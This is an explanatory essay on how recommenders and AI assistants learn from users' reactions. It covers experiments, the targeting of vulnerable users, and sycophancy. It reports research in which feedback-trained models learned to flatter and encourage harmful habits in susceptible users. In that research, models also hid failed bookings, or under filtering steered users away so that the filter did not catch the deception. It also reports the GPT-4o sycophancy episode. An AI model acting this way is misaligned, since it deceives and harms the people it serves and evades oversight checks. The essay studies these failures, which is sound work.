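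Such findings also go out of date quickly. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025) repeated earlier audits with automated accounts in January and February 2025. Earlier researchers had found that following a creator shaped the feed most, but in the 2025 audit watching a video had the strongest effect. Accounts that behaved identically got feeds that were only about 10% similar, compared with 35% in an audit more than three years earlier. The drop could reflect more exploration or just a wider range of videos.

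Even these results are shaky. Some conclusions depended on the measure of similarity, and when the team requested its accounts' records from TikTok, most of the likes and follows were missing. The recommender may never have received them, which would make watching look more important than it is. The team also couldn't obtain the code behind the 30% to 50% estimate. If researchers with months to study TikTok cannot tell how much it experiments, an ordinary user has little chance of knowing when she is part of an experiment.

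### A week of altered news feeds

The best-known dispute about consent concerns an experiment that Facebook ran for a week in January 2012. Without telling them, Facebook filtered posts with positive or negative words out of the news feeds of about 690,000 users. *Emotional Contagion*, part of the social research textbook Bit by Bit, reports that people who saw fewer positive posts then used slightly fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones, and that people who saw fewer negative posts did the reverse.

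When the study was published in 2014, it caused an outcry because users had agreed only to Facebook's ordinary terms and no outsiders had meaningfully reviewed the study's ethics. The researchers had written that accepting Facebook's data policy counted as informed consent, but Discover's *Facebook Experiments on Users Faces Blowback* reports that the company did not change that policy to allow research on people until four months after the experiment ended. The reaction surprised the researchers, the journal and Facebook, according to *Unexpected expectations* (Hallinan, Brubaker and Fiesler, 2019), and apologies followed.

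American rules on human research did not require Facebook to do more. Chow reports in *Journal responds after controversial Facebook emotion study* that the journal's editor-in-chief said a private company had no obligation to follow those rules, though he was concerned that people had been unable to opt out. Michael Luca of Harvard Business School told Discover that a university ethics board would probably have approved the study. Facebook's lack of specific consent was also normal for the industry. *Ethical Considerations When Companies Study and Fail to Study Their Customers* notes that most of what companies learn from people involves no voluntary, informed agreement to the particular study.

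### Experiments that nobody designs

The people running Facebook's experiment chose what to remove from the feed and stopped after a week. A committee could have reviewed their plan beforehand. A contextual bandit, by contrast, selects each trial automatically and runs indefinitely.

Bird, Barocas and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring or Exploiting?*, call this autonomous experimentation and argue that its particular risks have had too little attention. They apply three principles from research ethics: protect people's autonomy, minimise risk, and distribute it fairly. Their short paper raises good questions but does not document harm. MSN's system published a new model every five minutes, so no committee could have reviewed each trial. Reviewers or users could only judge the general rules, including what the system may try, how often, for what reward, and which sensitive areas it must avoid.

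The principle of fair distribution also applies to the choice of algorithm. Epsilon-greedy gives every visitor the same chance of being experimented on, whereas LinUCB experiments more on people who resemble few earlier visitors. A company that switches from epsilon-greedy to LinUCB to lose fewer clicks may shift the burden onto unusual users without deciding to.

The general arrangement is harder to review for an AI assistant than for a news recommender. Editors at MSN approved every story before the system could show it to anybody, but an assistant writes its replies as it goes, so a reviewer can't read all the options in advance.

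### The risk of not testing

Companies that experiment can reasonably reply that a service has to show people something, and that an untested default is also an experiment, but one from which nobody learns. In a 2015 post for Harvard Law School's Petrie-Flom Center, the legal scholar Michelle Meyer uses the term "A/B illusion" for people's tendency to object when a company gives half its users A and half B, but accept it when a powerful person imposes A on everyone on a hunch. Meyer and Christopher Chabris argue that running the test without consent is sometimes the more ethical choice.

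Psychologists disagree about how common this instinct is. One team concluded from seven replications that it is "neither generalizable nor robust". Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli replied in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* (2023) that the team's own direct replication had reproduced the effect perfectly. Meyer's argument does not depend on which side is right, since an untested policy can do harm whether or not people notice the inconsistency.

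The Chinese video platform's sleep campaign is a good example in her favour. Telling people to go to bed sounds harmless, and most platforms could have launched such a campaign for everyone without complaint. This platform withheld the boost from some users, and without that comparison researchers could not have discovered that the boost increased late-night viewing.

The argument is weaker when the company measures only clicks, because users then bear the risk of a trial that can't show which version is better for them. The argument also doesn't explain why companies so rarely tell people about their experiments. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* accepts that the risk in an A/B test is usually minimal, but advises researchers who study sensitive topics or potentially manipulative methods to use a site they control, where they can ask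 for consent or explain the experiment afterwards.

### Exploring in the open

Engineers usually mix exploratory items into a list without labelling them, because they assume people would ignore them if they were labelled. Kim (2021), in *An Empirical Analysis on Transparent Algorithmic Exploration in Recommender Systems*, tested that assumption with 94 online workers. Each chose films with two versions of a recommender, one that hid the exploratory films among the recommendations and one that put them in a separate, labelled list. People gave significantly more feedback on the exploratory films when these were labelled. They also rated the labelled version higher for trust, satisfaction, novelty and diversity.

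The study was small, and people who try both versions in one sitting may guess which one the researcher prefers. But *Interactive Content Diversity and User Exploration in Online Movie Recommenders* (2023) supports the same conclusion. In that field experiment, an interactive interface that let people reach a broader range of films raised both engagement and satisfaction. Recommenders may therefore benefit less from secrecy than engineers have assumed.

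Openness does limit what a service can learn. People who open a list of experiments are probably more adventurous than those who don't, so a service that experimented only on these volunteers would learn less about how everyone else reacts.

The simplest experiment an assistant can run openly is to offer the user a choice. The tutoring system that shows a student two answers in different styles already does this, and any assistant unsure of a user's taste could offer two drafts and let her pick. This works for differences she can judge on the spot, but she couldn't tell from two drafts whether a year of blunt advice would serve her better than a year of gentle advice. To find that out, the assistant would have to try one of them on her for a long time.

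## Whether learning systems single out vulnerable users

A year of gentle advice might suit most people but seriously harm a man whose drinking is getting worse. He is a vulnerable user, meaning someone who is easier to harm or steer than most people because of age, illness, distress, addiction or circumstances. An assistant that learns from users' reactions can end up treating him worse than everyone else, even if nobody at the company intends it.

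### How targeting arises without intent

Suppose people tell an assistant about a habit that worries them, and it can reply candidly or with flattery. It learns from thumbs-up ratings. Most users prefer candour, but 2% are in a bad way, write late at night and like to hear that everything is fine:

| Users | Share | Approve of a candid reply | Approve of a flattering reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most users | 98% | 70% | 60% |
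| Late-night users | 2% | 50% | 95% |

A system that can't tell the groups apart has to treat them alike, so it is candid with everyone, because candour earns an average reward of 0.696 and flattery 0.607. A system with access to the time of each message can raise the average to 0.705 by staying candid with most people and flattering the late-night users. Its code contains no rule about people in distress. Like every contextual bandit, it chooses by differences in how people react.

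With these approval rates, a system that treats everyone alike would switch to flattery only if more than about 18% of its users were susceptible. Below that level, the preferences of other users protect the susceptible ones, but personalisation removes that protection, however few susceptible users there are.

The system has to explore by trying flattery on late-night users before it can learn that they like it. If it uses epsilon-greedy exploration with ε at 10%, late-night users get a flattering reply 5% of the time. In 10,000 conversations, that would produce ten flattering replies to late-night users, of which nine or ten would probably earn a thumbs-up. If these users liked flattery no more than candour, a result that good would occur only about 1% of the time. Exploring less would delay the discovery but not prevent it.

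A betting company's system could do the same with free bets. Customers who are trying to stop gambling may be among the most likely to accept one, so a system rewarded for bets placed would send them more offers, even if nobody had labelled them as addicted. A study would need to compare personalised offers with offers sent at random to show that this happens. Finding that people with gambling problems receive more offers would not be enough, because a company that rewarded its most frequent customers would produce the same pattern.

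### Why the average looks fine

Imagine that the company in the first example runs an A/B test of the personalised assistant against the old one. The table adds what the replies are really worth to people, which the company can't see:

| Users | Rating, old | Rating, new | Real worth, old | Real worth, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most users (98%) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Late-night users (2%) | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
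| Average | 0.696 | 0.705 | 0.696 | 0.688 |

The average rating rises from 0.696 to 0.705, so the new version passes. On a service with a billion users, the 2% would be 20 million people.

Even a perfect measure of worth would fall by only 0.008 on average, and a gain of 0.01 for everybody else would more than cancel that. Breaking the ratings down by group doesn't help either, because ratings rise most among the people the new version harms. The company would have to compare groups on a measure it doesn't train on.

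### Teenagers and Instagram

The most detailed evidence from a real recommender is Meta's research on Instagram. During the 2023–24 school year, Meta asked 1,149 teenagers how often they felt bad about their bodies after using the app, then sampled by hand what they had seen over three months. *Instagram Shows More 'Eating Disorder Adjacent' Content to Vulnerable Teens* (Reuters, October 2025) describes the results from an internal document. For the 223 teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies, 10.5% of what they saw showed bodies prominently, judged body types, or dealt with disordered eating or negative body image, compared with 3.3% for the others. Posts on "mature themes", risky behaviour, cruelty and suffering also made up 27% of what the first group saw, against 13.6% for the others.

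On average, body-focused posts made up 4.7% of what each teenager in the sample saw. This average doesn't show that the share was more than twice as high for about a fifth of them.

Meta's researchers wrote that "it is not possible to establish the causal direction of these findings". At least three explanations fit:

- The posts made some teenagers feel worse.
- Teenagers who already felt bad searched for such posts or followed accounts that published them.
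- Teenagers who already felt bad lingered on such posts, and the recommender learned to show them more.

Only the third explanation involves a learning system singling people out. It could be true even if the posts didn't cause the unhappiness, so doubt about causal direction weakens it less than it weakens the claim that Instagram makes teenagers unhappy. Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician at the University of Michigan who reviewed the research for Reuters, favours this explanation, noting that much of what people see on social media comes from the feed and not from searches. But feeds also include posts from accounts that people chose to follow, and the reported figures don't separate those from posts the recommender chose.

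They also don't show what exploration contributed. Random exploration would show both groups the same share of these posts, so it can't by itself explain a threefold difference. But it may have given the system its first evidence of which users would stop to look at them.

Meta found that its existing screening tools, built to catch posts that break its rules, missed 98.5% of the sensitive content that might not be suitable for teenagers, so a filter would have had trouble keeping these posts away from anyone. The company told Reuters that since July 2025 it had halved the amount of age-restricted content teenagers see.

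Facebook's earlier research is weaker evidence. The Wall Street Journal (2021) published internal slides, one of which read "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls". That figure was a share of girls who already had such issues, not of all girls. Facebook later added notes to its slides on teenage girls, saying that the results were based on participants' own impressions and that the method could not support claims about cause. The company had an interest in playing the findings down, but it was right about these limits. Asking girls what made them feel worse also doesn't show whether the recommender treated them differently from anyone else.

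Simulated accounts avoid part of this problem. An auditor can register two accounts as 13-year-olds and program one of them to linger on dieting videos. No real teenager's feelings about their body influence either account, so if the feeds differ by more than chance, the lingering is the cause. The auditor needs many accounts of each kind, because audits of TikTok have been hard to reproduce. Even a clean result would show only how the recommender responds to scripted behavior. The auditor would still need data from real teenagers to learn whether unhappy ones behave like the script and whether the videos make them feel worse.

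Arturo Bejar, a former Meta employee, and four nonprofit groups called Instagram's safety measures for teenagers "woefully ineffective", according to AP News' *Instagram's 'deliberate design choices' make it unsafe for teens despite Meta promises* (2025). If they are right, the recommender can show harmful posts to any teenager, but this doesn't establish that it singles out the unhappy ones.

### An assistant that learned whom to flatter

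For assistants, the main evidence is an experiment in which language models played the users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines what would happen if a company trained an assistant directly on its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Carroll had earlier led the work on penalising recommenders that shift people's preferences.

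The team started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its maker had already trained to behave safely. In each round, the model held a batch of conversations, and a second language model rated its replies from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The researchers treated the top-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the model to produce more replies like the thumbs-up ones and fewer like the thumbs-down ones, then repeated the process with the updated model until the ratings stopped rising.

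They did this in four settings, with about 128,000 different opening situations in total:

| Setting | The simulated user | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Describes a temptation, such as drugs, theft or violence | Encourage it |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails out of the user's sight | Pretend the booking worked, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users go ahead |
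| Politics | Asks a question that reveals a political view | Agree strongly, however extreme the view |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. In one therapy conversation, the model told a pharmacist with a gambling habit that her plan to take medicines from work and sell them was clever, and advised her how to avoid getting caught.

At first, all the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, which is unrealistic for therapy because many real people would rate a hard truth more highly. The researchers therefore made most of the therapy users respond well to good advice and only a minority reward harmful encouragement. Background notes suggested that this minority was gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when the minority made up only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone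 else appropriate advice. When the team gave a trained model two cases that differed only in the user's character traits, one user got sound advice and the other got encouragement.

In a version where half the users were susceptible, the researchers made favourite colour the only clue to which users those were. Susceptible users liked red and the rest liked blue. The model learned to target the red group faster than it had learned to target gullible users. Williams and colleagues suspect that the word "gullible" had made the model more careful at first. Deleting sensitive facts from an assistant's memory may therefore give little protection if harmless facts correlate with them.

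In another version, the opening messages gave no clue about whether the user was susceptible, so the model had to judge from the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with other users. An assistant that is poor at recognising vulnerable people can thus harm other users too.

The model explored only through the ordinary randomness with which a language model picks its words, and this was enough for it to find better-rated replies. Williams and colleagues expect that stronger exploration would make the manipulation more effective.

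The model also didn't need to plan far ahead, because the conversations it trained on lasted only one or two turns and flattery earns its thumbs-up immediately. The researchers called the behaviour "feedback gaming" because it exploits weaknesses users already have and doesn't require lasting change in them. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the second view, that the reward causes the harm, than for the third.

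### Why filtering made some behaviour subtler

Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data often reduced the harm, but no version that Williams and colleagues tried worked reliably. They had another model, GPT-4o-mini, check each conversation before training and remove the ones it judged harmful. They tried a general instruction, a written set of principles, a five-point scale of harm, and a version that turned the rejected conversations into examples of what not to do.

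In the booking setting, the model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and learned instead to steer people away from booking, for instance by raising doubts about the trip. Admitting the error still annoyed users and the filter blocked lies, so the best-rated conversations that remained were those in which the user gave up on the booking without learning about the error. Training then reinforced the behavior that had produced those conversations. Explicitly telling the filter that users could not see the errors and that hiding them was deceptive made little difference.

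In therapy and politics, the filter caught most of the openly harmful conversations. The model still learned harmful behaviour from borderline cases that passed.

Adding standard safety examples to the training did not help much either, even when they made up three quarters of the data. It improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could give its makers false confidence. Standard tests for sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter people at the expense of truth or their interests, often missed the harmful behaviour. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no worse than the original on these tests or on a test for toxic language. The tests contained none of the cues that set off the harmful behaviour.

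### How far the simulation can be trusted

All the users in the experiment were simulated. The researchers chose the 2% figure to see whether a small minority was enough, so it is not an estimate of how many people would reward harmful advice. They also made some situations artificial. The booking tool always failed, and users who took a harmful action then had a good experience, which raised their later ratings. The experiment shows that if some users reward harmful replies and the system can recognise those users, ordinary training can teach it to give them such replies. Both conditions seem likely to hold for some real users, but the experiment can't show how often real training would have this result.

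Williams and colleagues repeated the main tests on three sizes of Google's Gemma-2, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and found the same increase in harmful behaviour. The result is therefore not a quirk of one model, although all of these models are far weaker than today's assistants. Running the tests with real users would be hard to justify, because it would mean repeatedly deploying a worsening model to people who describe addictions or violent urges. As a partial substitute, the team cites a 2024 study by Jiaxin Wen and others in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead real evaluators about whether answers were correct. Those evaluators were harder to target than users would be, because a model usually knows nothing about the evaluator who will judge its answer.

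### Who fares worst with chatbots

Research on real chatbot users can show who does badly, but that doesn't establish whether a system singled them out. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers randomly assigned 981 people to use text or voice and to have different kinds of conversation. None of these differences had a significant effect on outcomes such as loneliness. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, but that finding is correlational, so heavy use may be a cause of loneliness or a result of it.

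*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), a smaller trial, also found little average effect, with no significant change in people's social health or relationships over 21 days. Participants who saw the chatbot as more human reported a greater effect on their relationships, and those with a stronger desire for social connection tended to see it that way. With 183 participants, the trial could have missed a serious effect on a small group.

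Newer randomized evidence is less comforting. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, had 625 ChatGPT users give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group and spent more time with other people, and the difference in loneliness remained two weeks after they went back to AI. Most of them had used AI mainly for practical tasks, and some said that during the break they asked other people for help they would normally have got from AI. A useful system can therefore leave people lonelier even if it doesn't flatter them. The result is an average, so it doesn't show whether isolated people are affected most.

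The largest claims about vulnerable users come from correlational work on Character.AI, a service where people talk to chatbots with invented personalities. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American users. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in August 2026 as *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*. People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship, and people who did so reported lower wellbeing. The link between companionship use and lower wellbeing was stronger among those who used the chatbots intensively or confided in them more. Heavy use in general was associated with higher wellbeing, so the purpose of use seems to matter more than the amount.

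These findings are equally consistent with a system that harms isolated people and with unhappy people looking for company wherever they can find it. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) goes further than the data allow. People with small social networks were more likely to use chatbots for companionship, but the study found no evidence that the link between this use and low wellbeing was stronger for them than for better-connected users.

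Following the same people over time could help separate cause from effect. In *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 439 of 1,182 Character.AI users answered a second survey about a year after the first. Those who had used chatbots intensively at the start were more likely to use them for companionship later, and people with high use at the second survey reported lower wellbeing and less time with others. But the second survey measured use, time with others and wellbeing together, so the study can't show which came first. Use at the start did not directly predict later wellbeing, and the estimated indirect effects were very small. Nearly two thirds of the original group did not answer the second survey, mostly because they had left the website where they were recruited.

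Personalisation itself has been tested less on real people. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, had 992 people ask language models for advice every day for five days. Some of the models used earlier conversations or answers to a survey about the user. People who talked to these models sought advice and shared information differently from the rest. When people tell an assistant more about themselves, it has more to adapt to, including any weaknesses. But these models only read the information as background and did not learn from a reward during the study, so the study could not test whether they would learn to use those weaknesses to get better ratings.

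## What happened when chat assistants learned from users' reactions

Several companies have trained assistants on users' reactions. The fullest accounts come from Meta, which rewarded a chatbot for heart emojis, and OpenAI, which rewarded ChatGPT for thumbs-up ratings. In both cases, users seemed to like the new version more, but it was worse in other ways.

### Rewarding a chatbot for hearts

Chatbots usually learn how to reply from paid raters who follow written guidelines. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) added the reactions of people using Meta's chatbot, Meta AI. Users can give a reply a heart, which Meta calls a love reaction, and about one reply in a thousand gets one.

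The team preferred hearts to thumbs-up ratings because hearts better predicted whether new users would still be active one to two weeks later. When the share of a person's first-day replies with a heart was ten percentage points higher, the odds of staying active were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. Meta therefore chose this reward partly because it went along with engagement. The training had three stages:

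1. **Predicting hearts.** The team took a million replies from the chatbot's logs, a tenth of them with hearts, and trained a small language model to estimate the chance that a reply would get one.
2. **Checking the predictions.** For ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the predicted scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual changes in hearts in live tests.
3. **Training the chatbot.** A larger model wrote four replies to each prompt, and the training reinforced the one with the best score. Some prompts were scored for hearts, and others for helpfulness or safety by models trained on expert judgements.

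Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in every version, while the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Meta then randomly assigned users to the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts. The helpfulness and safety figures in the table come from separate tests on fixed sets of prompts:

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million replies (approximate) | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
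| Change in hearts | (baseline) | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies to prompts designed to provoke them | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The version with the most weight on hearts began ending conversations for no reason. When somebody typed gibberish, it repeatedly said goodbye. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. People often send a heart as they finish a pleasant chat, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. Training on hearts therefore rewarded goodbyes, which often came at the end of conversations that went well but didn't cause them to go well.

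Exploration might have prevented this mistake. If the chatbot had said goodbye at random moments in a small share of conversations, Meta would probably have learned that users give few hearts to unprompted farewells. But its logs contained only farewells that an earlier chatbot had produced without this randomization, presumably when most of those conversations were ending anyway.

The 28% rise is far too large to be due to chance. The 9.7% rise is less certain than it looks because Han and colleagues treated every prompt as independent, though one person may send dozens. Even the larger rise amounts to only 280 extra hearts per million replies, and getting them changed the model's whole manner. It became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks.

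Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where a warm tone may be part of what people want. But the model that predicted hearts was poor at telling true replies from false ones. It also sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because people seldom send a heart to a chatbot that has turned them down. Meta relied on the separate safety reward to correct for this.

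### The update that testers doubted

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company trains its models on a mixture of rewards, including ones for being correct, safe and well liked. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the shift larger.

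OpenAI had several chances to notice the sycophancy before the release. Results from its standard tests generally looked good, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy, even though staff had discussed the risk. Users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

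The A/B test had the same weakness as the invented test of the late-night flatterer, because OpenAI had trained the updated model to get thumbs-up ratings and then judged it partly by those ratings.

After the full release, OpenAI needed only a weekend of user feedback and internal monitoring to see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the old version on Monday. Users' reactions had both misled the company and helped to correct it. This may be because users give a thumbs-up to a single reply, and a compliment that is pleasant once can become tiresome or alarming by the twentieth time.

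OpenAI gives no figures for how much each change contributed, so we can't tell from its account whether the ratings were the main cause. Meta's three versions differed only in the weight given to hearts, so they are better evidence that rewarding users' reactions can make a model less helpful. However, the behaviour in OpenAI's case was more dangerous.

### Whether people reward flattery

OpenAI's explanation assumes that users' ratings sometimes favour agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues tested this in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), using three public collections of human choices between replies. They counted how often the preferred reply was more agreeable than the alternative, and subtracted how often it was less agreeable. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. In many cases, people were favouring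 agreement with a user who was right.

The results varied more when the user was wrong. On Chatbot Arena, a website where members of the public vote on replies to their own questions, the gap reached 23.4 points for invalid moral claims. In Community Alignment, which recruited people in five countries to study differences in values, people slightly preferred the less agreeable reply to such claims. A thumbs-up in ChatGPT is more like a vote on Chatbot Arena, so it may be one of the worse sources of reward for training a model to give moral and personal advice.

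A slight bias can also grow during training. In another experiment by the same team, AI judges scored a small model's replies. Some judges' instructions stressed a value such as supportiveness or social harmony, while others' stressed its opposite. After ten rounds of training, models trained with the first kind of judge agreed inappropriately 0.34 percentage points more often than models trained with the second. After 1,000 rounds, the difference was 2.95 points. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, so the size of the difference is weak evidence about ordinary training. The result does suggest that a company could stop using its customers' ratings and still train a model to flatter, if the AI judge's instructions equate kindness with agreement.

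### Sycophancy since the rollback

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B results looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to testers' impressions and try some updates early with volunteers. It did not promise to stop using thumbs-up ratings as a reward.

OpenAI's next major model, GPT-5, released in August 2025, was less sycophantic. On OpenAI's own test, its standard version scored 0.052 for sycophancy, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early live tests, sycophancy was 69% less common in responses to free users and 75% less common in responses to paying ones, according to passages from OpenAI's documentation quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*. GPT-4o stayed available to some users until OpenAI withdrew it in February 2026. *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model*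 (Silberling, 2026) reported that GPT-4o was still the company's highest-scoring model for sycophancy at the time and was at the centre of several lawsuits over self-harm and delusions.

OpenAI has since begun to test for emotional reliance as well as flattery. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes an October 2025 update, made with help from more than 170 mental health experts, that reduced replies falling short of OpenAI's standards in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that the model should not encourage people of any age to form an exclusive or dependent relationship with it. In tests of how models treat teenagers, Astra did better on emotional reliance than its predecessor. These tests use deliberately hard cases, so they don't show how often the problem arises in ordinary use.

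Sycophancy varies widely between models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models from five companies 3,298 messages designed to elicit agreement, and the rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. The newest OpenAI model tested was GPT-5.2, so the results don't cover systems released in late 2026. They still show that a chatbot can be useful and popular without much flattery.

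### Longer chats, switched models and accepted code

Companies have also rewarded assistants for other kinds of user behaviour. An early example is Chai, an app for chatting with invented characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine and colleagues, 2023) describes how a model was trained to predict signs of engagement, such as whether the user would keep talking. The chatbot wrote several candidate replies, and the app sent the one this model scored highest. In live tests on groups of 10,000 new users a day, conversations became up to 70% longer, and retention rose by more than 30%.

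Chai's underlying model was tiny by today's standards, but it is still useful to compare its results with Meta's. Both companies used logs to predict how users would react, then favoured the replies that scored highest. Chats got longer at Chai, which rewarded continued conversation. Meta rewarded hearts, and its model started saying goodbye when there was no need to. This fits the view that the harm comes from the choice of reward, and it shows that an assistant trained on users' reactions won't always try to keep them talking.

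ChatGPT's model router is closer to a contextual bandit. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, the router decided whether a fast model or a slower, more careful one should answer each question. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company continuously trained it on when users switched models, which replies they preferred and whether answers were correct. Like a news recommender, the router chose from a short list. A user who switches models gives more information than a reader who ignores a headline, because she picks an alternative and tries it. The signal is still ambiguous, because she may want a better, quicker or friendlier answer. Measured correctness gave the router a reward that did not depend on whether users liked the answer.

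Coding assistants have an unusually clear signal, because a programmer either accepts a suggestion or doesn't. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, explained in September 2025 how it retrains its autocomplete model on these choices, with new versions going out to users within hours. In its illustration, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25 and staying silent earns nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward is

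0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model gains by making a suggestion only when that chance is above 25%. The retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a rate 28% higher than before. A penalty for unwanted help had made the assistant less intrusive. Acceptance is still an imperfect reward, since a programmer may accept code with a fault that she finds a week later.

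Few of these systems explored in the technical sense:

| Case | Rewarded reaction | How the system learned | Exploration on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | Hearts | In batches, from logs | None beyond ordinary variation in wording |
| GPT-4o update | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down | In batches, before release | None beyond ordinary variation in wording |
| Chai | Signs of engagement | In batches, from logs | Little, since the app sent the top-scoring reply |
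| GPT-5 router | Switches, preferences and correctness | Continuously | Users tried alternatives by switching |
| Cursor | Accepted suggestions | In rounds a few hours apart | Varied suggestions from the current model |

Meta's training generated four replies to each prompt, but another model scored them and users never saw them. The A/B tests at Meta and OpenAI compared only finished versions of the assistants. The best-documented failures of assistants trained on reactions therefore happened without deliberate exploration on users. Banning such exploration would not have prevented these failures if the company had still rewarded replies for earning hearts or thumbs-ups.

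Cursor came closest to a system that tries things and adjusts to users' reactions. Its results are encouraging but may not carry over to personal advice, because a programmer can check a line of code much more easily than most people can check advice about their marriage.

### What an assistant remembers

An assistant can also adapt to a person without further training, by using stored notes about them. After the April rollback, OpenAI said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. Researchers have since found a broad effect in many models, though they tested memory systems they had built or bought, not ChatGPT's.

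Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 American students. They then asked five models for advice about personal conflicts posted on Reddit, with and without those conversations as context. Reddit readers had judged each poster to be in the wrong, and a reply counted as sycophantic if it did not hint that the poster was at fault.

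Giving the model a short profile of the user, drawn from the conversations, raised the rate of sycophantic replies by 45 percentage points in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 in GPT-4.1 Mini. Llama 4 Scout changed little with a profile, but its rate rose 25 points when it was given the conversations themselves. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change with either.

Length may be part of the problem, since some models in the same study also became more agreeable when given long conversations unrelated to the user. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a long series of science, mathematics and coding questions slightly reduced inappropriate agreement, by 1.45 points on average. Conversations that revealed somebody's personality increased it by about two points, even when that person was not the user.

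A one-paragraph profile that matched the user, placed directly before the question, had the largest effect in the tests. It raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by 7 points on average. The rise was 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the models seem to have been responding to information about the user. However, all the users were invented, and their profiles were probably tidier than real ones.

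The way a system stores memories also matters. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, simulated users who expressed a mistaken belief in one conversation and asked a related question in the next. They compared models that could read the whole earlier conversation with models that received notes from one of three commercial memory products. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 abandoned an answer it had got right without any background and adopted the user's mistake:

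| Background | Science and medicine | Moral dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Whole earlier conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

The researchers mainly blame the step that turns a conversation into notes, which tends to keep the user's belief and drop the assistant's correction. With Mem0, it made almost no difference whether the assistant had originally supported the mistake or argued against it. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) proposes a test for a related problem, in which software agents save a user's claims to lasting memory, so agreement in one conversation can affect many later ones.

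The moral results are harder to judge than the scientific ones, because an assistant that personalises its advice is supposed to take the user's values into account, and a note about those values may look like a request to apply them. Bensal and colleagues used dilemmas on which most people agree, so it is more reasonable to call the changed answers mistakes. On questions where thoughtful people disagree, the same change might count as good personalisation.

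None of these models had learned from the user's reactions, so a company could stop training on ratings and still have an assistant that agrees more with people it has notes about. Earlier training may have made the model inclined to please, and the notes then supply details of what would please this person.

### Attachment to a way of speaking

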